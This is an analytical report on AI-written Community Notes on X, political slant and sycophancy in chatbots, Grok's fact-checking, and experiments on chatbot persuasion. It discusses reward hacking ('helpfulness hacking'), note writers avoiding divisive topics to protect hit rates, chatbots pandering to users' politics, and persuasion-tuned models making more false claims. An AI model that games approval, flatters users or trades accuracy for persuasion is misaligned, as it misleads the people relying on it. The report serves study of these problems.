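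AI writers produced 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that by May, eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes. In June, the Community Writer, built by the Community Notes staff, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed to users. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to appear as notes by anyone else. The number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

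Users still decide which Community Notes appear on X by rating them, but most of the notes they approve now come from X's own software. X describes the system as controlled by users, not by the platform or an AI.

Whether AI notes do better than human ones depends on the comparison. R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes had appeared by March 2026, against 8.9% of human notes. But AI writers can choose only from posts that users have already flagged, and those posts may be easier to correct. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes by the researchers' own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, and found that 13.1% of the AI notes appeared, against 18.0% of the human notes.

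Timing probably explains much of that result. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first, and the typical human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the typical AI note. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

The paper reports that AI notes got better ratings than human notes across the political spectrum, but with a much smaller advantage on the right. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), the estimated advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters and 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The model implies that human notes did better among raters far to the right.

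Since February 2026, X has also let people help revise AI-drafted notes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these collaborative notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. Revision made the notes more helpful, but only 1.8% were rated helpful enough to appear, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. Few people rated the collaborative notes, and most who rated a first version did not rate the second.

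### Accuracy

None of these acceptance rates measures accuracy. The closest evidence comes from the reasons raters tick when they are less than fully satisfied with a note. In Li and Bakker's study, on posts with both AI and human notes, these raters marked AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% and 22.6%). The AI notes also cited sources that a media-rating service considers more credible, and fewer raters called them biased.

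Raters were more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed (36.6% against 25.7%). The R Street Institute describes a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. Many rejected AI notes seem to be accurate but unnecessary.

This is reassuring about careless errors, but much less so about convincing ones, because a rater who believes a false note will not mark it as incorrect. Li and Bakker's writer also used general-purpose models that had not been trained on note ratings, so their results may not apply to a writer trained on those ratings.

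### What a writer trained on approval might learn

Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that a model rewarded for approval might learn to write polished, well-sourced notes that are wrong, a problem they called "helpfulness hacking". It might also adopt a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. X has since built such a model. Its Community Writer uses a version of Grok trained on what people previously found helpful, and another Grok model that rejects drafts it predicts raters will dislike.

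A writer could also seek approval by being vague. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measured vagueness by asking whether people would apply a statement in the same way. Take the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. If x is the average probability that raters give to the rule permitting this, the ambiguity score for the case is

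4x(1 − x)

The score is 0 if everyone agrees, 0.36 if x is 0.9, and 1 if raters are evenly split. A statement's overall score is its average over many such cases.

In two large public discussions, vaguer statements did not attract broader support, contrary to what Dong and colleagues expected. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is some evidence that vagueness is a poor way to win broad support, though the team scored these statements using language models in place of human raters. The statements also came from public debate, and a model that tries thousands of phrasings might find vague ones that work better.

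An AI writer can also avoid divisive truths by not submitting notes about them. X's rules encourage this by tying the number of notes a writer can submit each day to its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by its total notes with enough ratings. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes on scams, of which 30 are rated helpful and none unhelpful, and 100 on elections, of which 10 are rated helpful and 5 unhelpful. Its hit rate is 17.5%. If it had skipped elections, its hit rate would be 30% and it could submit 500 notes a day, but users would lose the ten helpful election notes.

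The Community Writer filters its draft notes heavily before any person sees them. In June 2026 it drafted notes for 76,787 posts from X's largest feed of candidates and submitted notes for 8,981 of them, or 11.7%. Some of the other drafts had weak sources or covered trivial matters. Others may have been accurate corrections that the software expected one side to reject. Miller and colleagues do not report how many of the unsubmitted drafts were accurate. Having experts check a sample would help show what the filters remove.

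Some evidence suggests that AI writers can do well on contentious subjects as well as safe ones. In R Street Institute's data, 15.8% of AI notes about politics appeared, compared with 5.7% of human ones. But the AI figure covers only the notes that AI writers chose to submit.

X already requires every note submitted through its programming interface to include a source link. For posts with images or video, the Community Writer compares screenshots of the post and the cited pages, which should catch some notes whose sources don't support them. X also rejects drafts of collaborative notes that a language model scores as probably inaccurate. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI argue against a note and another defend it, so that raters see the weak points before they vote.

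When people rate the notes, they can reject ones that a model wrongly predicts they will approve of, but they may still approve notes from a model that has learned to fool them. The study in which medical professionals judged nearly all the vaccine notes accurate was done before AI wrote notes, so it doesn't show that AI-written notes approved by raters are accurate.

X's setup already allows a better test. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit notes from both X's specially trained Grok and an ordinary version, if both notes passed the filters. Fact-checkers could grade these pairs without knowing which model wrote which note. If the trained model's notes won more approval but contained more errors, that would be direct evidence of helpfulness hacking.

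## What chatbots say about contested questions

A note appears on X only after people on both sides have rated it helpful, but a chatbot's answer reaches the user without such a check. The UK government's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users had used one for political information, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

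### The *Financial Times* analysis

John Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026), argued that chatbots push people towards moderate and expert opinion, while social media pushes them away from it. For the claim about social media, he relied on an earlier column that compared the politics of people who post with those of the public. The radical left and right were over-represented among people who post, as were those who believed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism. The comparison shows who posts rather than what ranking algorithms promote, and a chronological feed could over-represent the same people.

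Burn-Murdoch based the claim about chatbots on conversations about 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political opinions. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reported that language models played the users, half with no stated politics and half with personas based on real Americans' beliefs. Each chatbot discussed each topic several times. To help assign users to chatbots, Burn-Murdoch used YouGov data on which chatbots each party's supporters prefer.

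In tests Burn-Murdoch ran in March 2026, Grok nudged most people slightly towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged most people slightly towards the centre-left, all by similar amounts. All four pulled hardliners on both sides towards the middle, and they almost never agreed with the conspiracy theories. Later versions may behave differently.

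### Measuring a nudge without real users

James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, called the analysis "at best, questionable" in UnHerd (2026). By his account, Burn-Murdoch did not measure any change of mind. He averaged each simulated user's opening opinion with the chatbot's response, using fixed weights:

opinion after = 0.8 × opinion before + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Burn-Murdoch cited a persuasion study published in *Science* to justify the weights. Rosen-Birch objects that the study's chatbots were told to persuade people, so the study does not show that an ordinary conversation moves everyone a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's view.

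He is right about that, but the weights affect only the size of the nudge. A more basic problem is that the formula almost guarantees hardliners will move inwards. Suppose opinions run from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Someone at 10 cannot move further out, and someone at 9 does so only if the chatbot's position is above 9. Even a chatbot that answered at random would average 5 and so pull the person at 9 in to 8.2. An even mix of posts at 1 and 9 also averages 5, so by this formula a polarized feed would look just as moderating.

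If Rosen-Birch has described the method correctly, the pull on hardliners is therefore weak evidence that chatbots differ from social media. The more informative results are where each chatbot stands and how rarely any of them endorses a conspiracy theory, since neither depends on the formula.

Rosen-Birch also complains that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. This is unfair, because Burn-Murdoch wrote that hardliners moved towards the centre on average "even when the AI bots know a user's political leanings".

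*AI Pandering*, a March 2026 preprint, seems to contradict him. In the study, language models with varied political personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, without stating their ideology outright. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the persona's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for the most extreme personas.

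Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can move towards its user's view and still be more moderate than the user. The table shows the results of applying Burn-Murdoch's formula to two hardliners and three invented chatbots.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Liberal who starts at 1 | Conservative who starts at 9 | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes position 5 with both | 1.8 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Moves halfway to each user (3 and 7) | 1.4 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
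| Agrees completely with each user | 1.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |

The pandering chatbot in the second row still narrows the gap from 8 to 7.2. But it gives two people different answers to the same question, which matters a great deal if the question has a correct answer. People who ask whether a vaccine is safe, for example, need the same answer whatever their politics.

Simulated conversations are a reasonable way to find out what chatbots say, because researchers can vary the user's politics and hold everything else constant. But they are a poor guide to what people hear in practice, because real users choose their own subjects and change the subject or leave when they dislike an answer. Many never ask about politics.

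### The centre and expert opinion as standards

Other critics object to treating the centre as the goal. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the political blog From Arse to Elbow, reports an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky about his survey data. The blogger concluded that the data were designed to accentuate differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that the far-left position on the scale was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, a nudge "away from fringe leftwing positions" may move people away from ordinary Democratic ones.

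The blogger also notes that moderate opinion differs from expert opinion. On climate change, experts do not stand halfway between the parties, so a chatbot that reports their view accurately will move a centrist to the left. A researcher who scored it only for political slant would count this as bias. Experts can settle much less about whether abortion should be legal, and a chatbot that pushed everyone towards one answer would be harder to defend. An average over 61 topics mixes these two kinds of question.

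The blogger adds that some fringe opinions turn out to be right and that chatbots will repeat experts' mistakes. Both points are true, but they are a weak argument against relying on experts unless some other source is right more often. Burn-Murdoch's strongest evidence here is his finding about conspiracy theories, because those claims are false rather than merely unpopular.

One alternative is to let users judge slant. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by a scholar named Hall, who hopes AI companies will survey their users about it and adjust their models as political norms change. Such surveys, like Community Notes ratings, would measure approval rather than accuracy. Hall also discusses letting people choose an AI that shares their values, and asks whether it is good if that AI "only tells you things you already believe".

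William Brady, who led the Bluesky study, and the psychologist Eli Finkel rejected the hopeful view in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They wrote that they wanted the argument to be true, but that their years of studying polarization had led them to the opposite conclusion. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) presented Burn-Murdoch's article alongside reports of "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions during long conversations with a chatbot. Such cases could be serious without affecting an average over thousands of simulated chats.

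### Slant that depends on who is asking

Most audits of political slant score a model's answers to a questionnaire, and they usually place it left of centre. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, repeated this with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They then told the models who was asking. The table covers 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, and gives the range across the six models.

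| Who was asking | Questions answered more like Democrats than Republicans |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| "A progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "A conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel measured the distance between sets of answers and report that the shift for conservatives was eight times the shift for progressives. By the simpler count in the table, the shift was 28 to 62 percentage points for conservatives and 10 to 17 for progressives. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because models that start at 75% have little room to move further left.

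Their explanation is that the models had already inferred who was asking. When asked to describe the person behind the questionnaire, the models mostly named a researcher, pollster or academic, and they predicted that this person wanted the Democratic answer 75% of the time. On this view, the usual left-leaning score is partly sycophancy. The evidence fits, but a model with left-leaning defaults might also attribute them to other people. Asking the same questions in ordinary conversation, without the multiple-choice format that suggests a pollster, would help separate the two explanations.

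The prompt's wording may also have exaggerated the shift. It began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", which could be taken as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican. When the person asking instead claimed to work for a conservative or progressive think tank, the pattern was the same but weaker, so this ambiguity probably explains only part of the effect.

The shift is still small enough to be compatible with Burn-Murdoch's result. On another questionnaire, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47 for the conservative. Someone at +1.5 would still hear a milder view than their own.

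*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) simulated more ordinary use in 7,500 conversations with systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The questions covered abortion, Catalan independence, climate change and Nazism, with pineapple on pizza as a control.

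Every system agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, but their responses on abortion differed greatly. GPT took the user's side. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude gave a position to 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, though it did not simply agree with them. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Some systems that agreed with users about pizza did not do so about abortion, so agreeing with users on politics is avoidable.

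On climate change and Nazism, five of the six chatbots kept their positions whoever was asking. Grok was the most accommodating towards climate sceptics. These results are more encouraging than those of *AI Pandering*, which found that chatbots' confidence in facts varied with the user. The difference may come from how long the conversations were and how much pressure they put on the chatbot. Timoneda cites research in which argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

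Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok. Grok 3 had accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. An audit that reported a single slant score could miss a change like this. In its own tests of seven chatbots, Brookings found that Grok was the only one to have changed notably as politics in Washington shifted. A *Washington Post* test reported in July 2026 found that ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments while Gemini tended to give both sides, according to Hindi (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

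Some chatbots also keep a memory of earlier conversations, which an audit with new accounts would not capture. An article listed by Columbia Journalism Review in April 2026 warns that this memory can shape the information people see. Timoneda found a similar effect within a single chat, where Grok adjusted its answers on gun control to suit users who had discussed abortion but had not mentioned guns.

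### Flattery outside politics

The most prominent measurement of sycophancy concerns personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint that *Science* published in 2026, tested 11 leading models of the time. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got sycophantic responses became surer that they were in the right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated those responses as better and were more willing to use the model again, which gives companies a reason to build sycophantic models.

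This shows that sycophancy was common in 2025, but not how much it affects answers about facts. Telling someone they were right to ignore a friend's calls is a different failure from telling them that an election was stolen. Timoneda's results suggest that a system can do the first without doing the second, because most of those that went along with users about pizza did not do so about climate change.

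### News and sources

Chatbots can hold firm on climate change relatively easily because the evidence is old and plentiful, but they have much less evidence about breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes a fact-checking failure during a conflict that produced AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled pictures from other wars. Glauser's *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026) cites another case, in which Grok wrongly said that a transgender pilot was responsible for a helicopter crash.

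Web search helps only if the right pages exist and the chatbot uses them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on false claims before and after publishing fact checks of them. After Full Fact published a fact check on AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models kept giving wrong answers. In another case, a chatbot cited fake news articles of the kind Full Fact debunks.

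Paying publishers has not solved this either. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Search failed completely 57% of the time, although some of the articles tested came from publishers that had licensing deals with OpenAI. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends connecting models to a curated database of evidence instead. Someone then has to choose its contents and keep them up to date.

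Findings about chatbots' errors on news also go out of date quickly, because companies keep replacing the models. Chara Podimata, a co-author of an MIT study of 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 American election, told Fortune (2025) that researchers should repeat such work at every election.

### Asking Grok to check a post

X offers the best record of people using a chatbot to check facts, because users do it in public. Someone who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and Grok answers underneath. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted about 1.67 million such requests in English between February and September 2025, addressed to Grok or to Perplexity, an AI search service with its own account on X. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

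For 100 of the posts, Renault and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. A later version of the paper used 188 posts, and there Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% among the fact-checkers, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*

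Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checker on 57.9% of posts, and a second fact-checker would have agreed only slightly more often, so Grok's disagreements were not necessarily errors. The posts people ask about are evidently hard to classify, perhaps because many mix true and false statements. The comparison does not show whether Grok's errors were more harmful than those of fact-checkers.

Grok and Perplexity agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. These contradictions are more worrying than the other disagreements because at least one of the chatbots must have given someone a badly wrong answer.

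Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and compared its verdicts with Community Notes on the same posts. Grok typically answered within a minute. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts in their main sample had a visible note, and the typical note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

Of the posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true. Community Notes doesn't help people who doubt a true post, because X's rules prevent notes that confirm a post from being shown. Volunteers had still written 2,981 such notes on these posts. The estimate that about half of the doubted posts were true relies on Grok's verdicts being right. Perplexity agreed with 84% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, but two systems that search the same web can make the same mistakes.

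Visible notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true, so Grok had judged true about a fifth of the posts with visible notes. The figure was similar in an earlier version of the study by Renault and colleagues, where, according to Glauser, the two bots judged true 21–28% of the posts that Community Notes had deemed misleading. Some of these disagreements are not direct contradictions. In Wack and Warren's data, 37% of the visible notes on posts that Grok judged true addressed framing, missing context or side details rather than the central claim. For the rest, nobody has established whether Grok or the note was right.

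Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so readers often cannot check them. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. X requires links in AI-written notes but evidently not in replies from Grok, its own chatbot.

Grok's answers also reach few people. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first three months on X, in spring 2025, in *Asking Grok*. The typical answer had 44 views and no likes, while a visible note appears to everyone who sees the post. Grok answers quickly, but the typical request to verify a post came six hours after it was published, by which time a post has usually received about half of its reposts.

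Grok and Community Notes might complement each other, with Grok giving a quick private answer and Community Notes a slower public one. Bobek and colleagues found that the number of requests to Grok about a post did not predict whether it would get a helpful note. But Grok may be drawing people away from Community Notes overall. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected the trend from the three months before Grok's arrival. In the three months afterwards, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below that projection. Three months is a short baseline, and this one began just after a presidential election, when interest in checking political posts may have been falling anyway.

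## Experiments on how chatbots change beliefs

Grok's verdicts on X can correct people only if people believe them. The best-known test of whether a chatbot can change a firmly held belief is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans recruited online to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only participants whose rating was at least 50.

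They randomly assigned these people to discuss either their theory or an unrelated subject with the model, and told everyone it was an AI. For the first group, they gave the model the participant's reasons and instructed it to argue against the theory. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Participants then rated the statement again.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who did not (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief fell by about 11 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 election and by 12 for theories about Covid-19.

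The 20% reduction the paper reports is in the belief score. Someone whose score drops from 80 to 64 still thinks the theory is more likely true than false. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect in that experiment was 1.15 SD, which is hardly comparable with the 0.03 SD from reordering feeds. Everyone started in the upper half of the scale, so starting scores varied little and each point of change equaled a larger fraction of an SD. The conversations also targeted one specific belief, whereas the feed experiment measured general feelings about the parties.

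When the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, belief in the theory had not significantly recovered. Immediately after the conversations, participants' belief in conspiracy theories that they had not discussed also fell by about 3 points.

*Science* later warned readers about the paper's data. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the effect still lasted two months, although some of the detailed figures above may change slightly. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots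 help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

### Facts, tone and trust

The conversations might have worked because of the facts, the chatbot's patience and politeness, or people's belief that machines are impartial. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations by changing one feature of the conversation at a time in two new experiments with 2,193 people.

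| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, points |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (GPT-4)** | |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
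| **Second experiment (GPT-5.2)** | |
| Standard | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Of the changes tested, only removing the facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. In that version the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Some of the 3.8-point fall might have happened anyway, since the first experiment had no control group and belief fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group.

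The null results are less precise than the table suggests. Each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. The researchers could therefore have missed a 3-point change from a warning or a debate format. The version without facts also removed several things at once, including sources and precise claims. So the experiment shows that evidence mattered most, but not which kind of evidence mattered or that tone was irrelevant.

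Across three experiments with 2,594 people, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale added only about 2 points to the drop in belief. Belief still fell by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. *Just the Facts* also cites an experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much.

Suspicion of a political motive may reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness more than a general distrust of machines does. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus among academic economists, and was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased. A chatbot with a reputation for favouring one party might therefore struggle to correct supporters of the other, even with accurate facts.

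Conspiracy theories about new events are a harder test for chatbots because there is less evidence to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the assassination attempt on Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Conversations with a language model reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations relative to the control participants, some of whom had read a fact sheet. The effect was smaller than in the original study. But after a second attempt two months later, people who had talked with the model were half as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories about it.

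### Persuasion on 707 political issues

If chatbots persuade people mainly by presenting facts, they should also be able to argue persuasively for opinions that are neither true nor false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested this on 76,977 British adults. Nineteen language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, such as immigration and housing. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

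The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved it by 11.8, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The effect faded much faster than it did for the conspiracy theories, perhaps because people keep hearing arguments on the other side of a political issue.

Tailoring the argument to the person, a common worry about AI propaganda, added only 0.4 points. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some approaches that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

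Conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where one tailored message had about four-fifths of the effect of a conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customized messages nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Conversation may help mainly by letting the model present more facts. If so, its advantage would depend on how many facts the single message already contained. Comparing a conversation with a message that made the same number of claims would test this.

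### Why more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims accurate. But several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion, points | Share of claims that were accurate, percentage points |
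|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The second row describes a procedure much like engagement-based ranking. The model drafted at least 12 replies, a second model predicted how much each would shift the participant's view, and the system sent the one with the highest score. The score did not reward accuracy. The loss of accuracy was small, but Li and colleagues feared this kind of result when they warned about training note writers on raters' approval.

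The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy more. With it, the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%, while the number of checkable claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25. A model asked for that many supporting facts probably runs out of accurate ones.

The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from false claims. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, and after accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no detectable effect from the number of false ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the persuasion and conspiracy studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

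The trade-off also has exceptions. Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A company could therefore make a chatbot more persuasive without making it less accurate, but it would have to measure both.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6, 16.0% of them inaccurate. So a user would get about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, but also 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

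This helps explain why the same ability can correct people's beliefs or mislead them. A chatbot persuades by producing relevant claims faster than the listener can check them. Conversations in these experiments averaged nine minutes, which would leave about 25 seconds for each of 22 claims. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers chose beliefs that were mostly false, so the chatbot had plenty of good evidence. If a chatbot is told to defend a weak position, it produces a similar stream of specific claims, and the listener can't easily tell that more of them are wrong.

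People can do this too, but more slowly. *Just the Facts* suggests that humans might be as effective as the chatbot if they could supply comparable evidence, but few people could do that for whatever subject a stranger might raise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders in written conversation.

### Candidates in three elections

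*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences between real candidates. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of two candidates and rated their preference between the two on a 100-point scale.

| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups afterwards, points | Gap when chatbots avoided facts |
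|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | – |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

These gaps compare people whom chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so they overstate the effect of a single chatbot. They aren't comparable with Hackenburg's figures, which use a control group. In the American experiment, most of the movement was among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3, according to a co-author quoted by Science in Poland.

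The effects were largest where people probably had the least settled views. Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among participants without strong views, those who heard the case for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case for a no vote. Similarly, in the experiment on X's feed, opinions on current events shifted but feelings about the parties did not.

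Several other effects were weak or absent. In Canada, the chatbots did not significantly change how likely their candidate's supporters were to vote. In the United States, they raised that likelihood by about 2 points relative to supporters who had talked to the rival chatbot, but did not discourage the opposing candidate's supporters from voting. In Poland, the chatbot for Rafał Trzaskowski made his supporters more likely to vote, while the one for Karol Nawrocki had no significant effect on his. Removing personalization in Poland did not significantly weaken the effect on candidate preference.

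Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told them to be truthful. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) attribute this to imbalances in the models' knowledge. They also report that about a third of the American effect lasted a month, and that political advertising typically shifts votes by less than one percentage point. But an advertisement can reach millions of people who did not ask to see it, so a campaign could still gain more from advertising than from a chatbot that few people choose to argue with.

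### From paid conversations to everyday use

Hackenburg's participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid, but they stayed for seven on average. People did not know when they enrolled in *Just the Facts* that it was about conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out, so the results don't come only from people who wanted to be corrected.

But the sample was more educated and less religious than the American public. In the second experiment, 5.1% of those assigned to the standard conversation left before the final question, compared with 0.8% of those who got a single message. People at home wouldn't be paid to finish, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far people would keep up such demanding political conversations outside a survey.

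People can also choose a chatbot that suits them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) examined fact-checking of news headlines with and without this choice. In the first study, each participant used both a chatbot that shared their political leaning and one with the opposite leaning. In the second, participants picked one of the two to check all eight headlines. Comparing the studies can help show whether choice changes the benefit of fact-checking, though participants still had to do some fact-checking.

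The chatbots in most of these trials were also told to argue. Ordinary chatbots are not, and a user who believes in a conspiracy theory may ask for more evidence for the theory. In *Just the Facts*, a chatbot told only to inform people worked about as well as one told to persuade them, which is encouraging. But it still had to provide counterarguments, which a sycophantic chatbot might leave out. Rand told The Wall Street Journal in *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) that commercial models mostly give good information, but that it is unclear how often they correct users instead of praising them.

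Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in real politics (Nature Asia, 2025). *Just the Facts* seems to weaken this objection because it found that warning people made no detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed a modest one.

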